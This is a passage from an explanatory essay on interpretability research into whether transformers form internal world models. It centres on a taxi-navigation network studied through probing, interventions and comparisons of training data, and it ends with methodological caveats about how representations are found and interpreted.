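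The strongest recent evidence for an internal model comes from a network that had seemed to lack one. In 2024, Vafa and others trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each described by its start, its destination and a series of turns. The most accurate network chose legal turns 99% of the time, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its choices, the map was full of impossible streets.

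In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside this network. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they removed the pattern for the taxi's current intersection and added the pattern for one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then output the turn that would have been right from that intersection. It never did so without the change, and patterns for random intersections worked only 8% of the time.

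The map also included streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern and gave the network a turn as input, the pattern that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets tested. The map therefore comes close to the standard that Richens and colleagues set for a world model, because it represents what an action would lead to. A separate component tracked the direction of the destination. Without this component, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places, so the map alone didn't explain how it navigated.

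The network's errors came from storing thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When the signal for the taxi's position weakened, as often happened late in a ride that was still far from its destination, the pattern for another intersection could become stronger and cause an illegal turn. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. A map reconstructed from the network's behaviour combined errors in locating the taxi with errors in the network's own map. The lookup table is the opposite case, because its behaviour reveals a model that it never uses.

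Training data made a large difference. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, one trained on random walks and the other on noisy versions of the shortest routes.

| Test | Shortest routes with noise | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection correctly read from internal activity | 12.2% | 89.2% |
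| Long rides without an illegal turn | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite forced detours | 0.2% | 63.1% |

A network trained only on sensible routes rarely has to find its way from an unexpected place. Random walks present this situation much more often, and the network trained on them had a better map and performed better after detours. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models trained to solve planning problems. The models recovered part of a world model, and more exploratory training data improved their plans on unfamiliar problems. These results support the idea that broad demands favour internal models, although they come from a few artificial tasks and don't show that a model is the only way to meet those demands.

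### Can an intervention prove that a model is there?

Changing a representation and watching the behaviour change gives stronger evidence than probing it, but Richens and colleagues warn that this method risks circular reasoning. Researchers usually conclude that a network has a model if it responds to the change as though the world had changed. In their view, this amounts to assuming that the network acts well after interventions. By the causal good regulator theorem, any agent that does so already has a causal model.

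The warning applies most clearly if researchers take the sensible response for granted. In the taxi experiment, the response could have turned out otherwise, and the random patterns show that an arbitrary change would not have produced it. Still, the experiment establishes only that this pattern guides the next turn as a position on a map should, not that the network would respond correctly to every change in Manhattan's streets.

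Interventions can also mislead if researchers are too free in deciding what counts as a representation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a complicated enough translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. They even matched untrained language models perfectly to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. Those models couldn't do the task, so the structure the researchers seemed to find came from the translation. They note that the problem doesn't arise in this form if only linear translations are allowed, but some networks may store information non-linearly.

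A simple translation isn't enough either if the input already contains the answer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* points out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country. Finding these facts inside a language model may therefore reveal more about its training text than about anything the network has computed. The paper proposes checking whether an equally simple formula could extract the same facts directly from the input. If it could, the network hasn't learned the model in the paper's sense.
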